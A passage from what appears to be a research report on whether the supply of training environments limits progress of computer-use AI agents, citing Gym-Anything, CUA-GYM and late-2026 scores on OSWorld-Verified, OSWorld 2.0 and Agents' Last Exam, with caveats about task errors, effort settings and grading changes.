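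The results from Gym-Anything partly support this argument. Skills learned on a small set of programs transferred poorly, but going from 50 programs to 200 brought steady gains and no sudden jump. However, Mechanize has thousands of programs in mind, and a model with 2 billion parameters may be too small to show the effect.

AI agents that build environments could also speed up the supply, and a reader at Redwood Research asked why Greenblatt did not give this more weight. He expected AI to help gradually, and guessed that it would be about three years before models could make high-quality environments mostly by themselves. Gym-Anything and CUA-GYM appeared within nine months and needed little human labour, which suggests that his guess was too cautious. But many of their tasks are too easy for the best models, and some have faulty checks, so they are not yet the supply of high-quality environments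 he described.

### Where agents stand in late 2026

The best agents have nearly exhausted the older, shorter tests and still fail most long tasks.

| Test | Agent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | Claude Mythos Preview | 85.4% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 85.0% |
| OSWorld 2.0, tasks completed | Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial credit | Claude Opus 5 | 77.7% |
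| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks, partial credit | GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | GPT-6 Astra | 59.3% |
| Agents' Last Exam, version 1.1 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 47.5% |

R&D World (2026) collected the OSWorld-Verified scores from developers' documents in June. Epoch AI found serious errors in about a tenth of the tasks, so scores may have little room left to rise. The test can no longer show whether new environments help the strongest agents.

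OSWorld 2.0 leaves much more room for improvement, but its scores have to be read carefully. An agent can earn most of the partial credit and still leave most tasks unfinished. Steel's leaderboard lists an agent from Simular with 73.0% partial credit and only 28.3% of tasks completed. It also lists Claude Fable 5.1 with 77.9% partial credit and 41.7% of tasks completed, but Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading. Even under the official settings, the benchmark lists two scores for Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort, 44.3% and 31.4%.

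Agents' Last Exam consists of long professional tasks with checkable results. On version 1.1, the leading agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba scored between 46.7% and 47.5%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored lower on this version than GPT-6 Astra did on a different one, which does not mean that it is worse.

Developers disclose too little to show how much of this progress came from environments. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra's abilities to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and also mentions "targeted training for professional environments", where "environments" may mean workplaces rather than training software. Kourabi and Patel say OpenAI bought its website replicas for an earlier product, ChatGPT Agent. They add that laboratories keep records of old rollouts and reuse them in various stages of training. An environment can therefore keep improving models after agents stop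 practising in it.

Meta has gone furthest in building its own environments, and its results are the most suggestive. Its model Muse Spark completed 15.8% of OSWorld 2.0 tasks in version 1.2 and 39.3% in version 1.3, a rise that would be expected if the supply of environments were the bottleneck. But version 1.3 also ran at a higher effort setting, which can make a large difference on its own. With no change to its training, Claude Opus 5 completed 19–22% of the tasks at low effort and 31–44% at maximum effort.
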